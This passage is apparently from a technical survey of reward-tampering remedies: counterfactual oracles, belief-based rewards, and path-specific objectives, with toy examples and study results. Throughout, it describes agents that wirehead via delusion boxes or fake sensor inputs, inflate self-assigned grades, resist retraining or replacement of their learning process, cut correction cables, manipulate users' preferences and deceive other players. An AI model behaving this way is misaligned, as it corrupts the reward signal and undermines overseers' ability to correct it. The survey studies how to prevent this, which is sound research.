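The method also requires a lot of computation, since the agent must simulate a second world alongside each future it considers. Everitt and colleagues think it probably takes about as much computation as the full Bayesian reasoning that direct learning requires, and they mention early work on approximating counterfactual models with neural networks.

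### An oracle that expects no readers

For a system that only answers questions, designers can occasionally make the hypothetical world happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call such a system an oracle. As a worst case, they assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, which would bring it the maximum reward.

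Their counterfactual oracle produces an answer o about some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months. With a small probability, an erasure event E occurs. Nobody then reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. Its reward is therefore

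R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle gets the best expected score by stating its honest expectation. One example is −(F − o)². The answer that would persuade people to release the oracle is useless to it, because no one reads it in the only case that brings any reward. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the prediction.

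Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was erased, each company earned between 0 and 25. When the public saw the prediction, the company earned 70% of that original profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6 and the oracle predicted 6, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in erased episodes but not in public ones, because it had learned to predict what would happen without its influence. An oracle rewarded for accuracy in public would do best to predict 10.5 for the same company, since 4.2 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, and this would inflate the profit by three quarters.

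The oracle learns only from erased episodes, so if 1% of episodes were erased, it would need about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 training examples. The automatic system must also be able to check the answer. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. And people must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

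Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes an oracle that needs no real erasures. It plans in a model of the world where people always see a blank screen. Its training data never includes a blank screen, so it has to work out how people would respond to one. Holtman interprets the random erasures in the original design as exploration that supplies this information. A more sophisticated learning system might instead use past occasions when people read answers to unrelated questions, since those answers told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would.

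The oracle's diagram in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* also has an actual world and a hypothetical one, but the oracle's reward depends only on the hypothetical world. An agent that pushes diamonds around needs a reward for changing the actual world, so its designers can take only the reward function from the hypothetical world.

### Corrections that do not count

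A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if its users would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose a robot carries firewood to a house and earns a reward of 1 for each load. It can bring ten loads a day across the lawn or eight by the path. Its default policy is to wait beside the user. After a day the user notices ruts in the lawn and changes the reward function to subtract 1 for every trip across the grass.

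In the hypothetical world, the robot spent the day waiting, the lawn stayed smooth, and the user never thought of the rule. So the robot still scores its plans with the old reward function, under which crossing the lawn is worth 10 a day and using the path is worth 8. Under the user's corrected function, crossing the lawn is worth 10 − 10 = 0. The robot doesn't try to prevent the correction and may even have predicted it exactly, but it keeps crossing the lawn.

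The result would be different if the user had been going to change the rule anyway, say because a gardener was due to reseed the lawn. The hypothetical world would then contain the same correction, and the robot would switch to the path when the new rule took effect there. If it had predicted the change, it would switch even if the real message never arrived.

Armstrong discusses the same problem in a case where people see the agent behave badly and change its goal. The agent's behavior caused that change, so the method discards it, just as it would discard a change the agent caused by manipulation. Armstrong doubts that a causal graph alone can distinguish the two, because in both cases a path leads from the agent's action through a person's opinion to the reward function. A reader commenting on the post suggests counting an influence as teaching if it brings people sooner to the view they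 would have reached anyway. That test would not help the owner of the lawn, who would never have thought about ruts if the robot had stayed still.

A different default policy would lead the agent to heed some of these corrections. If the default carried a few loads a day across the lawn, the hypothetical user would also see ruts and make the same change. If the default included a long interview about the house and garden, the real complaint would be good evidence of what the user would have said in that interview. But an agent much more capable than its default policy will make mistakes that the default never would, and it is most likely to disregard corrections of those mistakes.

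Like a direct learner, the agent still has an incentive to seek information, such as by repairing a broken receiver or pressing people for answers. It has this incentive only if the information helps it predict the feedback it would have received under the default policy.

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method is unsuitable when people want actual control over the agent. They offer an alternative for a button that switches the agent from one reward function to another. The agent's reward depends on two very unlikely events that nobody can influence: a random fault that presses the button, and a random fault that blocks anyone from pressing it. The new reward function counts only if the first fault happens, and the old one only if the second does. When the user presses the button successfully, the agent can rule out the blocking fault. Only the new reward function can then give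 it any reward, so it follows that one. The agent has no motive to influence the user, who can't affect either fault. However, even when the user is almost certain to press the button, an agent that considers the faults equally likely will devote half its effort to preparing for the case where the press fails.

### Letting users replace the learning process

The owner of the lawn could also try to replace the robot's whole learning process, including its default policy, with a fixed reward function that penalises crossing the grass. A counterfactual agent that foresaw this would have a reason to resist. By its current standard, a day on the lawn is worth 10 and a day on the path is worth 8, so it would give up any amount of reward less than 2 a day to keep its learning process unchanged.

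As with direct learning, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about its learning process, which here consists of its reward model and its counterfactual reasoning. The robot still plans for changes in its reward function, but it predicts 10 a day whether or not the user is about to replace the process, so it gives up nothing to prevent the replacement. After the user replaces the process, the robot plans with the new reward function and takes the path.

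The users can apply this remedy only if they notice the problem, which may not be obvious when the robot appears to accept every correction but ignores some of them. They also need to choose the replacement carefully. If they installed a process that took all future feedback at face value, and the robot anticipated how that feedback would change its reward, they would bring back the original incentive to tamper. The robot is also indifferent to the means of correction, as TI-ignoring agents usually are, so it might cut the cable that carries the new program if the cable lay across its shortest route to the woodpile.

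## Basing reward on what the agent believes rather than on what its sensors show

The designs described so far keep an agent from gaining by changing its reward function, but they assume that the function scores the true state of the world, S_t. A real reward function has to work from a camera image, a sensor reading or a report, so an agent can leave the function alone and feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so the car stops driving.

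To show such input tampering in a causal diagram, they place an observation, O_t, between the state and the reward. The function that produces the observation has a parameter of its own, written here as φ_t:

O_t = O(S_t; φ_t).

The agent's action can change the parameter φ, which creates the path A_1 → φ_2 → O_2 → R_2. Scoring the future with the current reward function does not remove this path, because the path does not pass through θ.

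Everitt and colleagues count a change as input tampering only if it alters how the observation relates to the features that matter for the task, beyond the range the designers intended. A robot changes what its camera shows when it turns its head, but its designers expect that. Holding a picture in front of the lens counts as tampering, even though the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it.

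### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares four agents, each with complete control over its own inputs. A device called the delusion box sits between the agent and the world and can turn any observation into any other. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes the program that the box will run.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
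|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward signal in its observations | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged by its observations, as soon as possible | Shows itself the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Replaces the world with a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many theories of its environment it can rule out | Avoids constant use, because signals it wrote itself teach it nothing about the world outside |

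Suppose the reinforcement learning agent believes the box exists with probability p, and expects an average reward of r per step, between 0 and 1, if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. Using the box then brings at least p per step, while not using it brings at most p × r + (1 − p), which assumes the maximum reward of 1 whenever there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3, and the agent can reach it by exploring. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not complete proofs. They add that a Gödel machine, which replaces its utility function only if doing so is better according to the old one, would not be safe from the box either.

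*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed attaching delusion boxes to ordinary learning environments as an experiment. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a grid with a tile that lets the agent modify its sensors so that every reward reads about 10^16.

### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and colleagues adapt the rocks-and-diamonds grid to input tampering. The agent now sees only four cells, above and to the right of it, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each visit to one tile adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible cells, and another tile adds fake rocks. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Trying to add a fifth clears them all.

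The grid holds one real diamond, and an agent that pushes it into the goal area earns 1 per step. An agent that instead fills its view with fakes and then walks to the goal area can earn up to 4, even with no real diamond there.

In this grid, the agent and the reward function share a camera, so covering the lens also blinds the agent. The diagram shows this drawback as a path from the observation through the agent's next action to a later reward. Losing sight weakens the agent's incentive to tamper but may not remove it, because the agent needs little more from its camera once the fakes are in place.

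If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could tape fake diamonds to that camera and keep a clear view through its own. Everitt and colleagues conclude that separate sensors strengthen the net incentive to tamper. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent has much the same advantage even with a single stream of observations, because it can change the reward signal and leave the other observations intact. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can tamper only by losing sight of the real environment.

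### Scoring the whole history

One remedy gives the reward function more to go on than the latest image. A history-based reward function receives every action and observation so far:

R_t = R(O_1, A_1, …, O_t, A_t; θ_t).

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) shows with a short argument that a suitable reward function of this kind exists. If there are any histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends, some reward function makes such behaviour optimal. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the designers pick a deterministic policy that reliably does the task. Since the history contains every observation and the action that followed it, the reward can depend on whether the agent has kept to that policy, and the function gives reward only as long as it has.

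On the diamond grid, the function would reward an agent that takes one step up and one step right, then stops. It would give no more reward after the agent visited the fake-diamond tile, whatever the camera showed.

But anyone who can write down this reward function already has the policy and could program the agent to follow it. The argument proves that a good reward function can exist even when the agent can tamper, though it does not show how to find one. A useful function would have to recognise when the task is finished and leave the agent to work out how to finish it. On the grid, it might count the agent's visits to the fake-diamond tile and subtract the fakes from the total. But its designers would need to know what the tile does, and a more capable agent might find a trick they had not thought of.

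A history-based reward function also cannot deter the agent from replacing it, because it can no longer penalise the agent once another function is in place. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine it with the earlier remedies, such as current-reward-function optimisation.

### Scoring the belief

The agent usually knows which diamonds are fake, because it remembers taping them on. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* uses this knowledge. Hibbard gives the example of a dog owner who cares about how the dogs really are and believes they are resting in the kitchen, out of sight. Watching a film changes what the owner sees but doesn't change that belief.

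Hibbard's agent first learns a model of its environment, q, from its actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the hidden states that the model considers likely:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where h is the history of actions and observations and z is a possible history of hidden states. The actions have to be part of h. Without them, the agent could not tell a diamond it has seen from a picture it has put there.

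In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent directly observes a true-or-false variable in its environment. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value, and it can overwrite its own observations. If it doesn't tamper, it is certain of the answer on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it always overwrites its observations, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it leaves them alone. An agent whose guesses were checked against its own observations would instead make each observation match its last guess and get 1 every time.

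Hibbard demonstrates the idea on two examples but does not prove it for agents in general. In both examples, the world keeps changing randomly, so the agent has to keep observing it. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without observing, so it would have no reason to keep its sensors clear.

Before the agent has learned its model, the designer also has to specify what the agent should value. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", to match later to something in its model. The match may fail, or the model may be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short summary of the approach, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, an error that could harm that person without any tampering.

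Everitt and colleagues write the agent's belief at time t as B_t, which summarises whatever in the history helps to predict future observations. B_t might be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, or the internal state of a neural network. The reward function becomes R(B_t; θ_t) and needs no camera of its own. When it plans, the agent scores the beliefs that each policy would lead to. Taping on a fake diamond doesn't change the agent's belief about the goal area, so the agent gains nothing by doing it.

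### A reason to stop learning

The agent's predictive model now helps determine its reward. If the agent can influence its later model, M_2, it might make itself certain that the goal area is full of diamonds:

A_1 → M_2 → B_2 → R_2.

To close this path, the agent evaluates the future with the beliefs its present model, M_1, would form. This applies current-reward-function optimisation to the predictive model and brings back the same time-inconsistency problem.

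Suppose M_1 represents its belief as two numbers, the probability that the diamond is in the goal area and the probability that it isn't. The reward is the first number. If the agent is 90% sure the diamond is there, its belief is (0.9, 0.1) and its reward is 0.9. Further training might produce a model that represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward function would then return 0.1, and the agent would get the most reward by keeping diamonds out of the goal area.

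A TI-considering agent, which plans for its later self's different aims, foresees this. The relevant path is

A_1 → M_2 → A_2 → B_3 → R_3,

where B_3 is the belief M_1 would form and R_3 is its score. The agent may therefore try to keep its predictive model as it is. It can still revise its beliefs when it sees something new, since this only requires running the model. But it has a motive to resist further training, even training that would make its predictions more accurate. It could also preserve its aims by adjusting the reward function to fit each new model. If the designers reliably made that adjustment themselves, retraining would pose less of a threat to the agent's aims.

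Hibbard's framework avoids the issue by making model learning automatic. The agent judges a predictive model by how well it fits past interactions, not by the future utility it would bring. The agent gains a motive to protect the model once its ordinary actions can affect the model's training.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its later actions will follow the model M_1. It has no instrumental control incentive on later models, provided that it assumes its later selves won't treat those models as evidence about the world. The reward function must also stay fixed, and the model must affect the world only through the agent's actions. Such an agent lets its designers retrain it, even when they are making a mistake. If they retrain the model and forget to adjust the reward function, the agent will start removing diamonds without having resisted or warned them.

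### Reading the belief correctly

Belief-based reward solves the problem of input tampering only if the reward function decodes the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent may seek out beliefs that the function wrongly decodes as success. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with no motive to tamper with its model keeps a stable relationship between states and beliefs, so its beliefs can be decoded, at least in principle.

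If reward depends on what an agent says it believes, the agent can still gain by misreporting. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95, while their measured quality was about 0.05. When outside scoring supplied the reward, quality reached about 0.20. A self-assigned grade is just another output of the model, so training can raise it without changing any belief behind it.

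Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, instead read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. They trained probes, small programs that estimate from this activity whether a claim is factual or a correction is sound. The probes supplied much of the reward for teaching the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct or retract its false claims. The trained model produced 10% fewer false claims on its own, and 58% fewer when probes also flagged doubtful claims and picked the best of 32 proposed corrections. In a separate comparison, choosing corrections with the probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than choosing them with the model's own written scores.

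During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original model. Training therefore could not change the beliefs that determined the model's reward, much as M_1 keeps its role in the design of Everitt and colleagues. The model could still learn to write text that misled the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues found that it learned the intended behaviour instead, but they say more training might change this.

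Their probes were trained on answers that another model had checked with web searches. If tampering succeeds, there may be nobody who can provide such answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a model that predicts camera images and may "know" that someone has tampered with the camera. It sets out the problem of how to train the model to report the tampering. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical images, one where a diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A program that reports what a human would conclude from the images gives the same answer in both worlds.

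*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) suggests that tampering may be easier to detect than hidden knowledge in general, because real and faked successes may differ in how several measurements relate to one another. A single yes-or-no reading would not reveal such a difference, but a video might. The paper calls this view speculative and says detection will probably not work in every case.

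### When the sensors never reveal the truth

An agent's belief about whether its task is complete can't contain more information than its past observations and actions provide. Training a model to predict observations also rewards it for tracking the real diamonds only if some future observation might reveal them. On the diamond grid, the agent starts with a clear view and can clear the lens again later, so tracking the real diamonds improves its predictions. It would not help if permanent fakes filled the agent's view from the start.

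*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) studies two related cases in a small model, a falsified report and a hidden observation. It removes the incentive to tamper by training the agent on a measure that depends on the actual condition of the person it should care for. This requires access to that condition during training, although some of the signal can come from reports.

When the truth is available but takes effort to find, the reward function can encourage the agent to look. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving reward only when it is clear that the task is done. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that a diamond is in the goal area, and looking would settle the matter. If the function gives a reward of 1 only when the agent is at least 95% sure the diamond is there, the agent gets nothing without looking and expects 0.6 if it looks. If the threshold is anything above 50%, the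 agent already gets 1, and looking would lower its expected reward to 0.6, so it has a reason not to look.

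## Counting only the effects that bypass a protected part of the world

The agents described so far could gain by interfering with their own reward function, the feedback that trains it, or the sensors that inform it. An agent can also gain by interfering with something that belongs to other people. The recommender system that Everitt and colleagues describe got more clicks by shifting its user's opinions, and their remedy was to reward it for the clicks predicted from the user's original preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes this remedy. The designers name a part of the world that the agent should not use as a means to an end, and the agent counts only the effects of its actions that reach its reward without passing through that part.

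### Delicate states and stable ones

Farquhar and colleagues call a state delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Political beliefs are an example. Few designers would want to write down which beliefs a recommender should encourage, and a system that tried to change them could do a lot of damage.

A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of the outcomes, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe one. Where the delicate state is the reward function itself, changing it may also remove the penalty for changing it. The law can also be an obstacle, since an agent that deliberately moves the price of an asset may be guilty of market manipulation even if its designers know which price they would like. Some institutions also depend on people ignoring certain consequences, as when judges apply the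 law without considering its political effects.

Even if the reward function leaves out the delicate state, the agent may still have an indirect reason to influence it, as the recommender did. Removing that reason makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They also describe a website that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their work, which prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker. The method is meant for states like these, which are hard to harm by accident but easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs may qualify, since most people can think for themselves and are influenced in many directions, but Farquhar and colleagues offer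 this only as a hypothesis. A single bad example can show that a state is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that a state is stable.

### Holding the delicate state at its default

The method relies on the path-specific effect, which Judea Pearl defined in 2001. An action's total effect includes everything that changes because of it. Its path-specific effect compares the action with a default action but lets the change travel only along chosen arrows of the causal diagram. Every other arrow carries the value it would have under the default.

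Farquhar and colleagues split the state at each time step into a delicate part, Z_t, and the rest, S_t. Each part can affect the other at the next step, and both can affect the reward. Suppose the agent is considering action a, the default action is ā, and Z_ā stands for the values the delicate variables would take after ā. The agent then maximises the expected value of

U_(a, Z_ā),

which is the total reward that would follow if it took action a while the delicate variables had the values Z_ā. (The path-specific effect also subtracts the expected utility of the default action, but this is the same for every a and so does not affect the choice.)

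In the diagram for this objective, no arrow runs from the agent's actions or the rest of the state to a later delicate variable. Since no directed path leads from the action to Z, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. Those influences still exist in the real world, so the action may well change Z, but the agent chooses as if it could not. Similarly, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if one path leads from its decision to the outcome and another leads from the outcome to its utility.

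Holtman gives an example in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a 2021 post by Armstrong and Gorman. A website suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one that doesn't appeal. The user clicks on a post about cats half the time. A first post about pandas gets a click only 40% of the time, but anyone who reads it becomes so keen on pandas that they click on all the others.

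| Posts suggested | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if the user's opinion of pandas never changed |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A standard agent suggests pandas. An agent that treats the user's opinion as delicate holds it at its original value, so it uses the last column and suggests cats.

Unlike current-reward-function optimisation, this method works even if another program reads the reward parameter θ and responds to it. When θ is the delicate state, the agent predicts the other program's response using θ's default value, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting θ.

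### Where the default values come from

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the delicate variables.

| Method | Values of the delicate variables | When it works | Earlier designs of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | Those that a trusted policy would lead to | The designers can simulate the whole system well | Counterfactual reward functions |
| Rule for natural change | Those that a rule predicts from the previous state | The designers know how the state tends to change by itself | None listed |
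| Frozen value | The present ones | The designers can record the state and expect it to change little | Current-reward-function optimisation; the recommender with a frozen model of preferences |

They consider the default policy the most principled choice and regard the other two as heuristics. Whichever method the designers use, the values must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the incentive returns. Taking the values from what the agent's behaviour actually causes would restore the standard objective. Decoupled approval, which asks for feedback on an action other than the one taken, also fits the scheme. Its default is a second action drawn from the agent's own policy.

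All these designs assume that the protected state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues say earlier work had not acknowledged this assumption, and they think it may be reasonable for a reward function that runs in isolation from the agent's ordinary activity. The assumption fails in the rocks-and-diamonds grid if a parameter tile lies on the agent's shortest route.

### Taking the default from the agent's own policy

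Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, had already formalised a similar objective, based on an idea of Chris Olah's. The agent maximises a utility U(C) but ignores any effect it has through a channel B, such as the source code of the program that computes its reward. Taylor scores a policy d′ against another policy, d:

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)].

Here B takes the value that an action drawn from d would cause, and C is the outcome of an action drawn from d′, given that value of B. The agent's own policy d serves as the default, and it is optimal if no other policy scores better against it. The agent must therefore find a policy that is a best response to itself.

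Taylor illustrates this with a game in which B is whether anyone presses a shutdown button.

| Action | Does it lead to a press? | Utility without a press | Utility with a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action remains the best choice once the agent is expected to take it. If the agent shuts down, nobody presses the button, so it would do better to make paperclips. If it makes 10 paperclips, someone presses the button, so it would do better to shut down. The only solution is to choose between these two actions with equal probability. Each then scores 5, because the agent treats the button as having a 50% chance of being pressed whatever it does. Destroying the button scores 4.5, so the agent does not destroy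 it.

The agent's score is 5, but its actual utility is always 0, because the button is unpressed whenever it shuts down and someone presses the button whenever it makes paperclips. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this circularity by recommending a default that does not depend on the agent's current policy.

A reader's comment on Taylor's post describes another weakness. Suppose the agent sees a coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple, and someone presses the button only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 2 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 1 if it isn't, and everything else is worth 0. An agent that used the coin to predict the press would average 1.5. Taylor's agent calculates as if the press were unrelated to the coin, so it always makes paperclips and averages 1.

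Farquhar and colleagues' default policy would help here because it predicts the delicate variables from the agent's actual situation, including the coin. A frozen value would make matters worse, because the agent would assume that the button stays unpressed, always make staples, and average 0.5.

### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues test the method in a small environment where an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path is so slow that the ice cream is worth only 1 when the agent arrives. The short path would earn it 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push the person into the river, which brings no reward in itself but clears the path.

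The person's position is the delicate state. A standard agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. The redesigned agent scores every plan as if the person stayed where they are now. Under that scoring, pushing the person doesn't clear the short path, so the agent takes the long path.

The last column of the table represents what the designers really want by subtracting 11 for each push. The agents never see this penalty. The designers could have added it to the reward in this example, but the method is for cases where nobody knows how to write such a penalty.

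| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Average after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pushes the person, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Redesigned | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Redesigned, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path, but takes the short one if the person is in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row sometimes pushes the person by accident. At the next step, the frozen value is the person's new position, so the agent now scores the short path at 10 and takes it. Farquhar and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the agent adapts to circumstances it did not set out to create. An agent that refused to take the short path would have a lower average score, even after the penalty, since the person would be in the river either way.

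The same behaviour shows that the objective does little to protect the person. It removes the agent's motive for putting them in the river but gives it no reason to pull them out or to be careful around them. Suppose another route to the ice cream were worth 1.1 but so narrow that the agent would knock the person in as it passed. The agent would prefer this route to the long path, because it calculates the value of every route as if the person stayed on dry land.

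Designers could instead penalise the agent for changing the delicate state, an approach known as an impact measure. A large enough penalty would make the agent avoid the narrow route, but it would also give the agent a new motive to control the state and keep it close to a baseline. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* that a recommender with such a penalty may try to stop its users from developing new interests. A path-specific recommender has no reason to change users' interests or to preserve them.

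Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, recommends an impact measure over a path-specific objective when designers know how the variable should behave and want to prevent any drift from that. For example, they may want a recommender to suppress material from political campaigners who are drawing its users into extremism. A path-specific objective gives the recommender no reason to do this.

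### Recommenders that change their users' tastes

A recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by learning what its users like or by making its users more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that a change in the training method alone can lead a system to make its users more predictable. An algorithm that learns only from the immediate result of each recommendation usually doesn't learn to do this. Population-based training, however, runs many systems side by side and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. A system whose earlier recommendations have made its users predictable is therefore more likely to be copied, even though no single update rewarded it for changing them.

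The effect appeared in a game where cooperating costs the agent 0.5 immediately but brings it 1 at the next step. The designers want the agent to consider only its immediate reward, so it should never cooperate. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost never cooperated, but agents from large populations often did.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates is then worse off, while the next learner to arrive in that copy gets the benefit. This reduced cooperation almost to its ordinary level in most cases, although cooperation remained as high as 20% in a small population with very frequent selection. Context swapping did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

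Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation to test path-specific objectives. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The system gets a reward of 1 for each click, and users who click become more likely to return. Users also become more interested in the topics the system shows them. Training lasted 2,000 steps, with a round of selection every 10 steps.

They treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a recommender could fairly build loyalty through good service. The redesign changed only the score that decided which systems to copy. For the frozen value, they calculated this score with the users' initial preferences. For the default policy, they used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. For natural change, they assumed that each user came to like their favourite topic slightly more at every step.

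Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three variants ended with less preference drift than training without intervention. The default policy did marginally better than the other two. None meaningfully harmed accuracy or noticeably changed how fast loyalty drifted, and each added less than 15% to the training time.

Context swapping at first seemed to reduce drift, but only because it slowed learning. Later it improved accuracy, and preferences drifted more. Farquhar and colleagues explain that it only weakens the incentive, since each learner eventually returns to an environment it has already influenced. The copies of the environment also diverge, so they stop being good stand-ins for what would have happened without the learner.

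The simulated users come to like whatever they see, so their preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random. An accurate system shows each user the same topics more often, so it changes their tastes faster whether or not it has an incentive to. Because the preferences are unstable, removing the incentive could slow the drift but not stop it. Unlike in the ice-cream example, the researchers had no corrected score for judging the result, because they did not know which preferences would be desirable.

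### Harm without an incentive

An agent can do systematic harm without having an incentive to do it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user whose favourite material is also the material most likely to radicalise them. A recommender that treats the user's views as fixed will still choose that material, because it gets the most clicks from the user as they are now. Ward and colleagues likewise warn that path-specific objectives do not prevent echo chambers. They suggest combining the method with others, but adding an impact measure would bring back some of the unwanted incentives.

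Armstrong and Gorman argue that the agent may even keep behaving as if it were manipulating the protected variable on purpose. Their example is a system that chooses opponents for new players in a mobile game. A newcomer who loses to a strong player with an expensive weapon may conclude that they lost because of the weapon, and buy it. To remove the incentive to arrange such matches, the designers have the system predict purchases as if the newcomer's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

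This works if the system is choosing between an opponent with a longsword and one with a flashier sword that is no better. Either opponent teaches the newcomer that swords are useful. With the original ranking restored, the system predicts that the newcomer will buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so it has no reason to choose the opponent with the flashier one.

Now suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. A newcomer who loses to it starts to overrate maces, but also learns how to use one. The system has to predict what a player would buy after learning about maces without overrating them, and it has never seen such a player. Its data fit equally well with the theory that purchases depend on the ranking and the theory that they depend on knowledge. If it adopts the second theory, it predicts that restoring the original ranking would make no difference, so it continues to push the mace.

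More data might include a few such players, but they would probably be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who does not notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on what this artist did.

In a reply to the post, Everitt and colleagues agreed that an agent may influence a variable it has no incentive to control, particularly when that variable is statistically related to its utility. They added "instrumental" to their earlier term, "control incentive", to make this distinction clear. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader definition of an incentive to influence, because under the narrower one, some of the influence it studies would count as an accidental side effect.

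Holtman suggests that the game's designers could also hold the player's knowledge at its original value. They could protect more variables, but each one would leave the system less able to increase purchases. Holtman adds that if they intended to go that far, choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

### Effects that no experiment can isolate

The system's difficulty with the mace is an instance of a general problem. Beyond a single time step, experiments cannot determine the path-specific effects that the objective requires. Suppose the agent's action changes S_1, which in turn affects both S_2 and the delicate variable Z_2. The objective counts the effect on S_2 but not the effect on Z_2. To score the action, the agent needs to know what would happen if S_2 responded to the new value of S_1 while Z_2 responded to the default value of S_1. No experiment can show this, because S_1 has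 only one value at a time.

In a simulation, designers can calculate both values and combine them, but elsewhere they need further assumptions. Carey points to Carroll and colleagues, who estimate a user's hidden preferences from gradual shifts in their behaviour over a long series of recommendations. Ward and colleagues note that this has so far been done only in a toy environment. Farquhar and colleagues argue that even a poor estimate removes the incentive, provided the estimated values do not depend on the agent's action. A poor estimate may lead the agent to choose badly, but not in order to influence the delicate state.

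Someone also has to draw the causal diagram and decide which of its variables are delicate. Drawing the diagram is hard when it is unclear how to divide the world into variables, and some variables, such as a person's beliefs, are difficult to observe. Farquhar and colleagues describe deciding which variables are delicate as a complicated ethical decision.

The same system can appear to have an incentive in one diagram and not in another. Carey gives the example of an agent trained by Q-learning, which estimates the reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram's utility is the reward, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the state that produces the reward. If the utility is the estimate, the agent's effect on that state counts as a side effect, although the physical system and the harm it does are the same.

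Designers can also protect too much. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) used path-specific objectives to stop an agent from deceiving another player. In the paper's first game, the agent is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and it can defend its position or retreat. The other player sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak agent. A weak agent gains 1 from retreating but 2 from avoiding an attack, so it defends to appear strong. When the other player's decision is protected, only the 1 for retreating counts, so the agent behaves honestly.

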